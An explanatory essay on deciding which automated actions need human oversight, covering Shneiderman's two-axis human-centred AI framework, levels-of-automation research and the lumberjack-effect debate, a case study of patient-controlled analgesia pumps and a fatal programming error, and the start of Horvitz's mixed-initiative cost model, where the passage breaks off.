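# Deciding which automated actions need human oversight: Shneiderman's human-centred AI guidance and how it fares in practice

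## The question and the ideas behind it

Human oversight of automation means that a person monitors an automated system and can approve, correct, stop or reverse what it does. Engineers have argued about it since computers began to run chemical plants and fly aircraft, and lawmakers now require it for some uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Most automated systems take many different actions, few of which need the same oversight, so anyone who builds, buys or regulates such a system has to decide which actions a person should approve, which a person should watch and be able to stop, and which to leave to the machine. The best-known guidance on that decision comes from Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. He calls his approach human-centred AI, which means designing systems that strengthen people's abilities while keeping people in control and responsible.

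*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) uses an ordinary lift as an example of automation done well, and it shows how actions can be sorted by how much human control they need. Passengers call a lift going up or down and then choose a floor, and a lit button confirms each choice. Between requests, software decides where each car should wait, adjusting for the time of day and the number of passengers. Passengers cannot change this, but firefighters and removal crews have override controls. Nobody operates the mechanism that keeps the doors shut between floors, or the triply redundant safety systems that hold the car if a cable breaks.

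The reasons for these arrangements differ. Only the passenger knows which floor they want. A poor choice of waiting floor delays someone by a minute, so the software can choose alone until a fire makes the normal rule wrong. The brakes must act faster than anyone could, and a button that opened the doors between floors would be worse than no button. Engineers call a built-in block like the one on the doors an interlock, which prevents a dangerous action no matter who orders it. How much human control a lift should have therefore depends on the specific action.

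### Before, during and after

A human overseer can step in at different moments. The overseer is "in the loop" if the system waits for their decision before it acts, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. An overseer can also read the audit trail (the record of what the system and its users did) later and correct what went wrong. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people doing this kind of oversight, calls periodic review with later correction "asynchronous oversight".

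Approving an action beforehand takes time, which is not always available. An airbag, for example, has to deploy before a driver could consent. Watching an action as it happens requires sustained attention and a control that can stop it in time. Reviewing it afterwards depends on reversibility, meaning how fully and easily someone can undo the action. Shneiderman's example is the stock-market "flash crash", in which trading algorithms lose billions of dollars within minutes. Market managers can often repair the damage if they have adequate logs of the trades, but the damage from a car crash cannot be undone this way.

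Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as oversight. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) treats human involvement in design and in later inspection of failures as important, but notes that the term usually refers to people overseeing a system while it runs. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines oversight more strictly. It describes a person in the loop as a necessary part of the decision process, whereas an overseer stands outside the normal process and can intervene without taking part in every decision. An overseer must also be prepared and have a real chance to reduce the risk. Common usage is broader and treats approval as a form of oversight, which is more convenient for comparing cases. But the stricter distinction matters because a clerk who must click "approve" on every case, with no time to read any of them, is in the loop without overseeing anything.

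### Ten levels, then four stages

The standard vocabulary for dividing work between people and computers comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remote-controlled vehicles that search the seabed and handle objects. They thought no one could yet build a fully autonomous machine for such work, so they described the steps between manual control and full autonomy. The table paraphrases their ten levels of automation in the condensed version that most later authors use.

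| Level | What the computer does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Chooses |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses from the shortlist |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes it or looks for another |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | Can veto |
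| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | May never hear of it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | None |

The change from level 5 to level 6 matters most for oversight. At level 5 the computer proceeds only "if the human approves", while at level 6 it allows "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". An absent overseer therefore blocks the action at level 5 but not at level 6. This is the boundary between a human in the loop (level 5) and a human on the loop (level 6). By level 10 the computer acts "ignoring the human".

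The scale became far more influential than its creators intended. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they meant it to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and never intended it as design guidance. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues went back to the original for *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) and found a three-page table with separate columns for what the human and the computer each do: request options, get them, select one, approve it, start it, tell the other party. Its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later authors dropped the columns and applied the numbers to whole machines. Johnson and colleagues point out that this makes little sense, because almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if one defines its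 task narrowly enough.

They also doubt that the levels run in order. Even at level 3, where the computer only draws up a shortlist, a person with no other way of learning the options cannot choose anything the computer left out, so it is not obvious who holds the power. Shneiderman objects instead that a single scale from human to machine control makes designers believe more of one must mean less of the other. The same assumption shaped the six levels that the US Society of Automotive Engineers adopted for driving.

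Sheridan helped refine the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so no single number on a ten-point scale can describe the whole task. In the lift, sensors and software gather and analyse the information, the passenger chooses the floor, and the motor moves the lift there.

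They also proposed criteria for how far to automate each stage. The primary criterion is the effect on the operator's own performance, because automation changes what people do as well as relieving them of work. The secondary criteria are reliability and the consequences of a wrong outcome. At a flood barrier, for example, gauges measure the water, software forecasts the surge, an official decides whether to close the gates, and motors close them. The designer first asks whether an official who sees only the finished forecast could still recognise a bad one. The designer then asks how often the forecast fails and how much harm each mistake does, since a needless closure delays shipping and a missed one floods the town. The answers might justify fully automating the gauges and motors but automating the decision much less.

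The model is better as a checklist than as a theory. Replying to fellow researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often don't match what happens in real settings. Johnson and colleagues object that the four stages still treat the parts of a task as separable, when automating one part changes the others. For example, automating the flood official's analysis changes the job of making the decision, even though the decision itself has not been automated.

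### What automation does to the overseer

Both schemes assume that a person assigned to watch or take over can do so. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic argument for doubting this. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial process plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to do the rest, which meant monitoring the system and taking over when it failed.

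Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly in a few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may have become a novice again. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time were relying on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

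To take over, an operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that monitoring is harder than it looks. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also had a deeper reason for calling monitoring "an impossible task". Engineers install the computer because it decides faster than a person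 and takes more factors into account, so the person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

Some of the paper's remedies amount to early rules for allocating oversight. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. If failure takes seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, and if no such response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. To keep their skills, operators could run the process by hand for a short part of each shift or practise on a simulator. The most successful systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators hardly ever have to step in.

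Bainbridge's short paper drew on a modest number of studies and did not find that automation always harms the operator. In one experiment it cites, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Another suggested that an autopilot frees pilots to think ahead when the aircraft itself has an emergency. The claim about fading skill has held up well in aviation. A review by the US research organisation MITRE cites a 2006 study in which pilots who used automation had weaker manual flying skills and cross-checked their instruments less effectively. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. They cite studies linking sustained AI use to lost skill, reduced vigilance and weaker critical thinking, though they describe some of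 this evidence as early.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, is a separate problem because it can affect people whose skills are intact. Mitchell and colleagues list it beside anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. For example, a doctor who sees the software's verdict before reading a scan may not form a separate opinion to compare with it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* argues more generally that overseers need some ability to judge independently of the system, and that this ability shrinks as they come to see the task through the system's representations.

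The two problems affect different kinds of oversight. Approval beforehand is especially prone to automation bias, because the person sees the machine's proposal before forming their own judgment. On-the-loop monitoring is prone to all the problems Bainbridge described. Moving an action from one arrangement to the other changes how the overseer is likely to fail, but may not reduce the number of failures.

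### Why keep a person involved

A design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration gives two reasons for involving a person: automation can fail, and the user is ultimately responsible for the task. Bainbridge's account of the jobs automation leaves to people adds a third, that people have to handle situations designers did not foresee. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, writes about the people affected by automated decisions, for whom oversight is a safeguard against inappropriate judgements by machines.

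These reasons often apply together, but they do not always justify overseeing the same actions. A benefits office might use software to calculate payments, flag suspicious claims and refuse some applicants. If the aim is to catch errors, clerks should review the kinds of decisions that the software often gets wrong and where they could spot the mistake. That probably excludes the payment calculations, and it may exclude refusals if the software makes them more accurately than the clerks do. If the aim is to handle novel cases, clerks should review the claims that resemble nothing in the office's records. The software may not identify those claims. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, lists as a myth the belief that systems reliably hand control to people in unusual situations.

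Concern about responsibility points to a different decision, the manager's choice of a threshold for flagging claims as suspicious. The manager makes that choice once, before any claim arrives, and it affects all of them. Respect for applicants is a reason to have a person hear from those who are refused, however accurate the software is, because they have an interest in explaining their case to someone who can change the outcome.

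The aims can also conflict. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a 2025 research seminar on human oversight, holds that effective oversight reduces the harm from human intervention as well as the harm from the AI system. A clerk who reviews every refusal will correct some of the software's mistakes and introduce others. If the clerk were there only to improve accuracy, the office would have to compare the two and might find that it should remove the clerk. The same finding would be a reason to train the clerk better if the clerk is there because applicants are owed a hearing.

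## Shneiderman's two-dimensional framework, with a pain-relief pump as the example

Shneiderman replaces the single scale from human to machine control with two axes. The horizontal axis shows automation, and the vertical axis shows human control. A designer can therefore add automation without reducing human control, and can aim for the upper right, where both are high. Shneiderman thinks such systems are more likely to be reliable, safe and trustworthy.

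One of his examples is the mobile phone camera, which sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands and difficult light. The screen previews the picture, and the photographer decides where to point the camera, how far to zoom and when to press the button. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the photographer can touch the person on the screen to correct it. They can also crop or brighten the picture afterwards.

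Control and automation can both be high in the camera because they mostly apply to different actions. The camera sets the exposure while the photographer composes the picture. A single action is harder to share. Either the camera or the photographer has to choose the point of focus first, and the touch screen only lets the photographer make the final choice. Sheridan and Verplank wrote their ten levels for one decision at a time, so a designer could use Shneiderman's map for the whole camera and still use the levels for the focus.

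### The four quadrants

The upper right quadrant is for complex tasks that people don't yet understand well and that arise in varying circumstances. Shneiderman describes it as the goal "often, but not always", and he also sees uses for the other quadrants.

High automation with low human control (the lower right) suits predictable tasks that engineers understand well, such as changing gear in a car with an automatic transmission, and tasks that leave no time for a person to act. Shneiderman calls this quadrant the region of rapid action, and it includes airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and defensive weapons. A defibrillator shocks the heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm, by which time the patient may be unconscious. Because nobody can correct such a device while it acts, Shneiderman asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring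 in use.

High human control with low automation (the upper left) is for activities people want to master, such as cycling, playing the piano, baking or playing with children. A self-playing piano would produce the tune without giving anyone the satisfaction of playing it. People may still want software to train them or review their performance.

The lower left holds simple devices with little automation and little human control. Shneiderman's examples include clocks, mousetraps and land mines. A land mine makes no calculations, and nobody decides at the moment of the explosion whether the person stepping on it should die. Low automation therefore doesn't guarantee that a device is safe or that a person controls it.

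A task's position in the framework can change as people learn more about it. Lifts once had human operators, but lift shafts are so standardised that engineers could automate most of the operator's work. Shneiderman expects the same of other tasks once their designs are proven, so a task that needs close human control today may need less later.

### Too much automation and too much control

Shneiderman marks two danger bands at the edges of the map. The one at the far right represents excessive automation. His main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers were so sure of an automatic control system that they left it out of the pilots' manual. He also cites the US National Transportation Safety Board, which warned in its report on a fatal 2016 Tesla crash against introducing automation merely "because we can".

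The other band is excessive human control, which lets people make deadly mistakes that a machine could have blocked. Shneiderman thinks we should treat these "human mistakes" as design failures, and interlocks are his usual remedy. Some cars will not start until the driver passes a breath test. Train control systems stop drivers from taking curves too fast. On a jet, the pilot can engage reverse thrust only after a strain gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground. A self-cleaning oven keeps its door locked above 600°F (about 315°C). Software can similarly check that a number lies within a permitted range.

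An interlock reduces someone's control, and Shneiderman admits that a badly designed one is annoying, giving the example of a car that locks its doors too often. A more serious problem arises when the designer did not foresee a situation in which the dangerous action would be the right one. An override control can help, but someone may use it by mistake. Designers have to decide for each interlock whether anyone should be able to override it.

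Shneiderman's main advice, to aim for high automation and high human control, has to mean high but not excessive, because maximising both would lead to the corner where the two danger bands meet. He explains the difference between high and excessive through examples rather than a rule.

### Three classes of use

Shneiderman separately sorts uses of automation by what is at stake. The least serious class covers consumer and professional applications, such as search engines, spell checkers and film recommenders. A mistake usually does little harm, and a wrong recommendation may even be interesting. The next class covers consequential applications in medicine, law, finance and the environment. Mistakes there can do substantial harm, but people may have time to think about a recommendation or consult a colleague, and they can sometimes repair the damage, as market managers can after a flash crash.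 Life-critical applications include cars, aircraft, military systems, pacemakers and intensive care units. They require rapid action, and the consequences may be irreversible.

The classes therefore differ in how severe a mistake is, how much time people have to reflect, and whether anyone can undo the result. These features do not always go together. A single bad recommendation on social media is trivial, but Shneiderman notes that malicious actors can manipulate recommendations to change the outcome of an election, which is hard to reverse. People may also have time to reflect and still not notice a problem. Google Flu Trends used people's searches to predict flu outbreaks so that health officials could send resources to the right places. Officials had days to question a forecast, but they needed some reason to doubt it. The system worked at first, then failed because its programmers had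 not anticipated changes in search algorithms and in how people searched.

A pain-relief pump does not fit neatly into any of the classes. It is a medical device, which suggests the middle class, but an overdose can kill, which suggests the highest. An overdose usually takes much longer to kill than a car crash, so a nurse may have time to notice it. The three features are more useful than the names of the classes for deciding who should control the pump.

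### One pump, four designs

Patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) lets a patient press a button to receive pain relief, usually an opioid such as morphine, from a bedside pump. Hospitals use it after surgery and for severe cancer pain. Only the patient can feel the pain, but the patient is a poor judge of how much morphine is safe, and too much can stop their breathing.

Shneiderman works through a design for each quadrant. With low automation and low human control, a drip bag delivers a fixed amount of morphine regularly. With more automation but little human control, a machine picks doses based on the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors. He points out that these sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels.

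With high human control and low automation, the patient squeezes a trigger to control the doses. This makes an overdose possible, so Shneiderman adds an interlock. After each dose, the pump ignores the trigger for a lockout period, typically 6 to 10 minutes. It also limits the total dose over one to four hours.

In Shneiderman's preferred design, high on both axes, the patient still squeezes a trigger, but sensors and machine learning set a dose suited to the patient and disease and prevent an overdose. The device explains how it works and why it limits the medication. A hospital control centre monitors hundreds of pumps, handles power cuts and other failures, reviews the audit trails and collects data to improve the next model.

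The table shows who controls each action in the four designs. Where Shneiderman names nobody, it assumes ordinary ward staff.

| Action | Drip bag | Automatic pump | Trigger with limits | Trigger with adaptive dosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide when a dose is due | Staff, in advance | Machine | Patient | Patient |
| Choose the size of the dose | Staff, in advance | Machine | Patient, within limits | Machine |
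| Block an unsafe dose | Nobody | Machine | Interlock | Machine |
| Watch for trouble | Ward staff | Ward staff | Ward staff | Ward staff and control centre |

The patient has less say over the size of the dose in the preferred design than in the simpler trigger design, but gets an explanation. The control centre gains considerable power over the whole fleet of pumps. The preferred design may well be better, but a single axis for "human control" doesn't show when control moves from one person to another.

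On pumps that hospitals actually use, a doctor commonly prescribes the dose size, the lockout and the limit, and a nurse enters them. The patient decides only when to ask. Suppose the doctor orders 2 mg of morphine per press, a six-minute lockout between doses and a limit of 30 mg in four hours. The lockout alone would allow ten doses an hour, or 80 mg in four hours. With the limit, a patient who pressed at every opportunity would receive the 15th and last dose after 84 minutes. The button then does nothing for a long time, however bad the pain is, so an interlock of this kind needs a member of staff who can reassess the order.

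### What happens with real pumps

An anaesthetist gave that order for a healthy 19-year-old woman after a Caesarean section, and she died of an overdose. Her nurse could not find a cassette containing 1 mg of morphine per millilitre and used one containing 5 mg. The evidence suggests that the nurse set the pump for the weaker solution. If so, each dose meant to be 2 mg contained 10 mg, and the 30 mg limit allowed 150 mg. The woman probably received between 100 and 115 mg over seven hours. Testers later found no faults in the hospital's pumps that could explain the overdose, although they could not locate one of the 76.

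A second nurse confirmed the dose, the lockout and the limit, which were all correct. She did not check the concentration, and she had no key to open the pump and read the label on the cassette. Later, a third nurse found the woman snoring loudly and could not wake her. She noted the pump's reading of 20 mg delivered, about a fifth of the likely true amount, and took no further action because the vital signs seemed normal. The interlock and the display both relied on the same wrong entry, so neither could reveal the mistake. The pump could store a log of 200 events, but staff left it in service after the death and investigators never obtained the log.

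The nurse who set the pump had programmed the same kind of pump at least 50 times a year without trouble, so a lack of training is an unlikely explanation. A contributor to a debate about these pumps in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (2000) argued that well-trained, attentive people still make mistakes and that more training cannot fully make up for poor design. This model displayed a concentration for the nurse to accept or change. In several fatal cases, the nurse or doctor seems to have accepted the first value displayed. Laboratory research suggests that a redesigned programming interface could nearly eliminate this mistake.

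Deaths of this kind are rare, but their exact rate is unknown. By 2000 there were reports of five to eight deaths from programming errors with this model, which the manufacturer said more than 22 million patients had used. Hospitals report only between 1.2% and 7.7% of harmful events. At those rates, the actual number of deaths would be between about 65 (5 ÷ 0.077) and 667 (8 ÷ 0.012), or between 1 in 338,800 and 1 in 33,000 patients. The higher figure may be too high, since hospitals might report a death more readily than a lesser injury. The estimates could also be too low, because the reports came mainly from the United States and hospitals elsewhere used the pump too.

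Less serious errors are more common. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication errors involving patient-controlled analgesia* (2010), a summary from a US government patient-safety site, describes nearly 10,000 PCA errors in a US database. About 6.5% of them harmed the patient, and the most common involved the wrong dose or quantity. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* reports that 0.19% of 82,698 children who had surgery experienced a device-related error, and about 63% of those had an adverse outcome, such as vomiting or inadequate pain relief. Most of the errors involved misprogramming.

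Hospitals have tried several remedies, which change control in different ways. One removes a choice from staff. *Standardised concentrations of morphine infusions for nurse/patient-controlled analgesia use in children* describes a hospital where staff used to prepare a syringe for each child according to weight. After the hospital switched to ready-filled syringes in standard concentrations, incident reports about nurse- or patient-controlled pumps fell from 34 to 20. That fall could be due to chance, but reports of staff giving the wrong dose or concentration fell from eight to none. Reports about expiry dates rose from two to five, presumably because ready-filled syringes are stored before use.

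Another remedy is a "smart" pump, which checks the nurse's entry against a library of drugs and warns the nurse when a dose looks wrong. *Attributes of errors, facilitators, and barriers related to rate control*, a 2023 review, includes a hospital where about three alerts a day led staff to reprogram a dose before the error reached a patient. The hospital also recorded 18 problems after it introduced the pumps. These alerts catch implausible numbers but could easily miss a plausible number that does not match the cassette, which was the problem in the fatal case.

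A breathing monitor would have a better chance there, because it checks the patient rather than the settings. Wong (2011) reports that over ten years the US veterans' health system investigated 129 events involving infusion pumps, of which 69 involved PCA. Its staff recommended pumps with a built-in monitor for exhaled carbon dioxide, and estimated that the monitors could have prevented more than 60% of the harmful PCA events. Such a pump is close to Shneiderman's preferred design, and it has the strongest case of the three remedies because it can catch an overdose whatever the cause. The 60% figure is an estimate from past cases rather than a trial result.

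The patient's button can fail as well. *Drug overdose due to malfunction of a patient-controlled analgesia machine* (Yi, Kang and Hwang, 2013) describes an overdose caused by an electrical short that made the pump register continuous pressing. Normally a patient who becomes too drowsy stops pressing, so control over timing is also a safeguard. The short circuit removed this safeguard while the pump still appeared to be responding to the patient's requests.

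### Six rules for the interface

Shneiderman believes that control depends heavily on the details of the interface. He offers six rules, which he calls the Prometheus Principles after the Greek god who gave people fire. They apply to a pump as follows:

- Consistent interfaces let users form, express and revise their intentions. The trigger should always request a dose, and nurses should enter concentrations in the same way on every pump in the hospital.
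- A continuous display should show the objects and actions that matter. For a nurse, these include the drug, its concentration and the amount left in the cassette.
- Actions should be rapid, incremental and reversible. Small doses let the patient find the right level of relief gradually.
- The system should acknowledge each action. A light or sound tells the patient that the pump has registered a press, and a different one could show that the lockout is blocking the dose.
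- Progress indicators show the current state. The patient could see how many minutes remain before the next dose, and the nurse how much of the four-hour limit remains.
- Completion reports confirm that an action has finished. The pump should confirm that it has delivered the dose, and distinguish this from merely receiving the request.

The rule about rapid, incremental and reversible actions is harder to follow on a pump than on a phone camera. Nobody can remove morphine from a patient's blood, and doctors can counteract it with another drug only if someone notices the problem in time. Small doses and lockouts compensate by limiting the harm one press can do, but the lockout also deliberately prevents rapid action. Shneiderman accepts that applying the principles usually involves trade-offs such as this one.

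The fatal case above also shows that feedback can mislead. The pump displayed the amount of morphine it had delivered, but it calculated this from the concentration the nurse had entered. A nurse who compared the display with the volume missing from the cassette could have found the mistake. A display is therefore most useful to an overseer when it shows something the machine has measured, or something the overseer can check independently.

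Good records matter for the same reason. AHRQ PSNet's *PCA Overdose* discusses another suspected fatal overdose whose mechanism nobody established. The doctor who wrote the commentary had investigated similar cases and found that the exact mechanism is often unclear. An audit trail might have shown the hospital whether to change the pump, the training or the supply of drugs, although it would not have saved that patient.

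### Where does "high" begin?

Shneiderman's map has no units, and he does not say how much control counts as high or how a designer could compare a patient's control over a pump with a driver's control over a car. Later authors have placed the same things differently. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, puts a word processor with a spell checker in the low-automation, low-control quadrant. But Shneiderman says designers have carefully arranged spell checking to preserve the user's control.

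Readings of the framework also differ on the quadrants. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls high automation with low human control "over-automation", and high control with low automation "over-control". Shneiderman puts airbags and piano playing, respectively, in those quadrants and warns only about the edges of the map. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) describes the goal as the most automation that still allows the highest level of human supervision. That instruction is clearer than anything on the map, but designers can't use it to tell when automation has started to reduce supervision.

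Shneiderman saw this gap, and his paper calls for "objective measures of the levels of control and autonomy" for different kinds of task. Later in 2020 he wrote that he expected others to challenge and refine his ideas, and to validate them through research. His book *Human-Centered AI* (Oxford University Press, 2022) includes a scale for trustworthiness, but this doesn't measure how much control anyone has. In a generally favourable review, *Human-Centered AI, by Ben Shneiderman*, Killoran and Park (2024) object that the scale relies on subjective items such as "fairness was tested". They worry that companies could use it as a superficial justification for what they were already doing.

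It is easier to imagine measuring control over a particular action. A hospital could record how long patients in pain wait for relief, and how often nurses notice a wrong concentration before it does harm. These numbers measure different people's control over different actions. Averaging them into one position on the map would lose most of what the hospital needs to know. The map is more useful for questioning the assumption that automation must reduce control than for choosing between two pumps.

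### Do control and automation trade off?

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have evidence that seems to conflict with Shneiderman's main claim. They found that more automation improves performance while everything works but worsens it when the automation fails and a person has to take over. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this conclusion in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020; "DOA" means degree of automation). Three of them had helped to draw it from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

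Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A design counted as more automated if the machine did more within one of the four stages of a task, or if it also took over later stages, such as choosing what to do. The researchers ranked the designs in each experiment by automation and by results. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree:

τ = (C − D) / N

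N is the number of pairs of designs, C is the number in which the more automated design did better, and D is the number in which it did worse. A correction allows for ties. A value of 1 means more automation always went with a higher score, and −1 means it always went with a lower one. The table gives averages across experiments.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average τ |
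|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The result for workload narrowly missed statistical significance, and the others reached it. The trade-off was largest in experiments where the more automated design not only analysed information but also chose or recommended actions. In these, the average for routine performance rose to +0.68, while the average for performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The researchers concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where it matters that they can take over. But only two of the six experiments in this group measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for a general boundary.

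The method has other limits. The researchers treated designs as different only if the original experiment had found a statistically significant difference, and they ignored its size. A bigger problem, which Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, is that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four used military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Results varied widely across the four. Airline pilots did better with more automation in routine conditions, air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure, and the military personnel did worse.

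Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with professional operators in a full simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. The operators used software that guided them through test procedures, with different degrees of automation. With more automation, they were no worse at handling a failure and scored higher on the study's measure of awareness. The researchers concluded that the lumberjack effect was of little use to people who design complex systems.

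Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed while the software that helped the operators kept working, so one would expect more help to be useful. The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. The operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them further out of the loop. But Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis included too few real operators, and they call its relevance to complex workplaces an open question. Their criticism of the simulator study is convincing, so the study does not refute the effect, though the evidence for the effect remains much stronger among students doing laboratory tasks than among professionals.

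The same researchers disagree about whether levels of automation are still worth using. Kaber defended them in 2018. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, his two main reasons were that levels are "handy" and that they are the best thing human-factors researchers can currently offer designers. He admits that results vary between experiments and wants more detailed levels tested in realistic settings. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that a handy model is not much use if its predictions are poor, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it. They add that several airlines tried rigid levels for their pilots and then dropped them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features separately, in combinations that do not form a single scale. This is good evidence for Shneiderman's view that a single scale misleads people.

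Mica Endsley, another leading human-factors researcher, defended levels of automation in the same 2018 journal issue, in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design*. In her slides *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, she treats the level as one of the choices a designer makes for each function, from fully manual work through help with decisions to full automation. She also describes an "automation conundrum", in which overseers become less likely to notice critical information and take over when they need to as a system becomes more automated and more reliable. *From Here to Autonomy*, her 2017 paper on the subject, proposes design changes that would help, so she regards the conundrum as a serious difficulty but not a reason to give up on oversight.

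Shneiderman has a reasonable reply to the meta-analysis. In those experiments, the researchers usually ranked a design as more automated when the machine took over choices from the person, so control fell as automation rose because of the ranking itself. The results therefore do not show what happens when a designer adds automation but leaves the person's choices in place, as in the phone camera. The advice to keep people involved in choosing actions even supports him.

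The conundrum is harder to answer because it can arise even when all the controls are still there. An operator who has stopped paying attention may fail to use an excellent override. Shneiderman's examples mostly show that control is available, whereas Endsley asks whether people can use it. Shneiderman lists fading skills and the difficulty of staying vigilant among the questions his framework leaves open.

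Shneiderman's claim seems to work best for people who tell a machine what they want, such as a patient using a pain pump. The patient presses the button when in pain and does not have to monitor anything. Better sensors and safer doses take nothing away from that decision, so automation and the patient's control can increase together. The trade-off between automation and control is most serious for people who have to catch a machine's mistakes, such as the nurse who must notice when the pump has gone wrong. As pumps become more reliable, the nurse will see fewer failures and find it harder to stay alert for one.

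### When there is no time for control

Ron Baecker, a computer scientist who also studies how people use computers, raises a different objection in *Human-Centered AI* (2022), a review of Shneiderman's book. He accepts that people can easily correct a speech recogniser by repeating themselves more clearly. But companies and governments also propose AI for driving cars, caring for old people and firing weapons, where people will have too little time to exercise control, or will decide that they have too little. Baecker thinks it is hardest to keep AI reliable and people accountable in these cases.

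Baecker's objection covers two situations that need different answers. In a car about to crash, the time limit is physical. In a care home, a robot could usually wait for a member of staff before lifting a resident. If the home bought the robot because it had no staff to spare, the lack of time is a result of its budget. Shneiderman's approach offers a clear answer for the care home, which is to design the robot so that a carer controls it and to employ enough carers.

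The physical deadline is harder to handle. In the region of rapid action, Shneiderman accepts full computer control and relies on design, testing and monitoring. He also proposes creating more time or preventing the worst outcomes. A pump's lockout gives the drug time to act before the next dose, and a collision-avoidance system slows a car before the driver has to react. He would have control centres supervise many machines at once, as air traffic controllers do with aircraft. HFES notes that his book adds displays that predict what a system will do next, which would give an overseer some warning.

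Shneiderman ends each part of the book with a "skeptic's corner", a chapter on objections to his own argument. He has not treated the question of how to combine human control and automation as settled, and in a 2022 interview with The Next Web he called it "the current grand challenge", especially for life-critical tasks in transport and medicine.

These answers work for an airbag because engineers know exactly what it should do and can test it in thousands of crashes. They work less well for a task that is both fast and poorly understood. The need for speed would put such a task in the lower right of the map, where the machine acts alone, but the lack of understanding would put it in the upper right, where people keep a high level of control. Shneiderman's map has no region for systems that nobody should build, whereas Bainbridge's advice on process plants allows for the choice not to build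 one.

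## A cost calculation for when a system should act, ask or hold back

Designers cannot use Shneiderman's map to determine how much control is enough for a particular action, but an older proposal offers a way to calculate it. In 1997 Shneiderman, who wanted to give people better direct controls, debated Pattie Maes, a computer scientist who favoured software that acts on the user's behalf. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, thought an interface could combine the two approaches. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out when software should act, ask or leave the user alone.

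His test case was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email and calendar program. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. It learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

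### Four outcomes and two thresholds

An assistant like LookOut can act or not, and the user may or may not want it to, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each one a utility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good it is for the user. The numbers below are invented. A means the assistant acts, G means the user has the goal of scheduling a meeting, and ¬ means "not".

- u(A,G) = 1: the assistant makes an appointment that the user wants.
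- u(A,¬G) = 0: the assistant makes an unwanted appointment, which the user has to delete.
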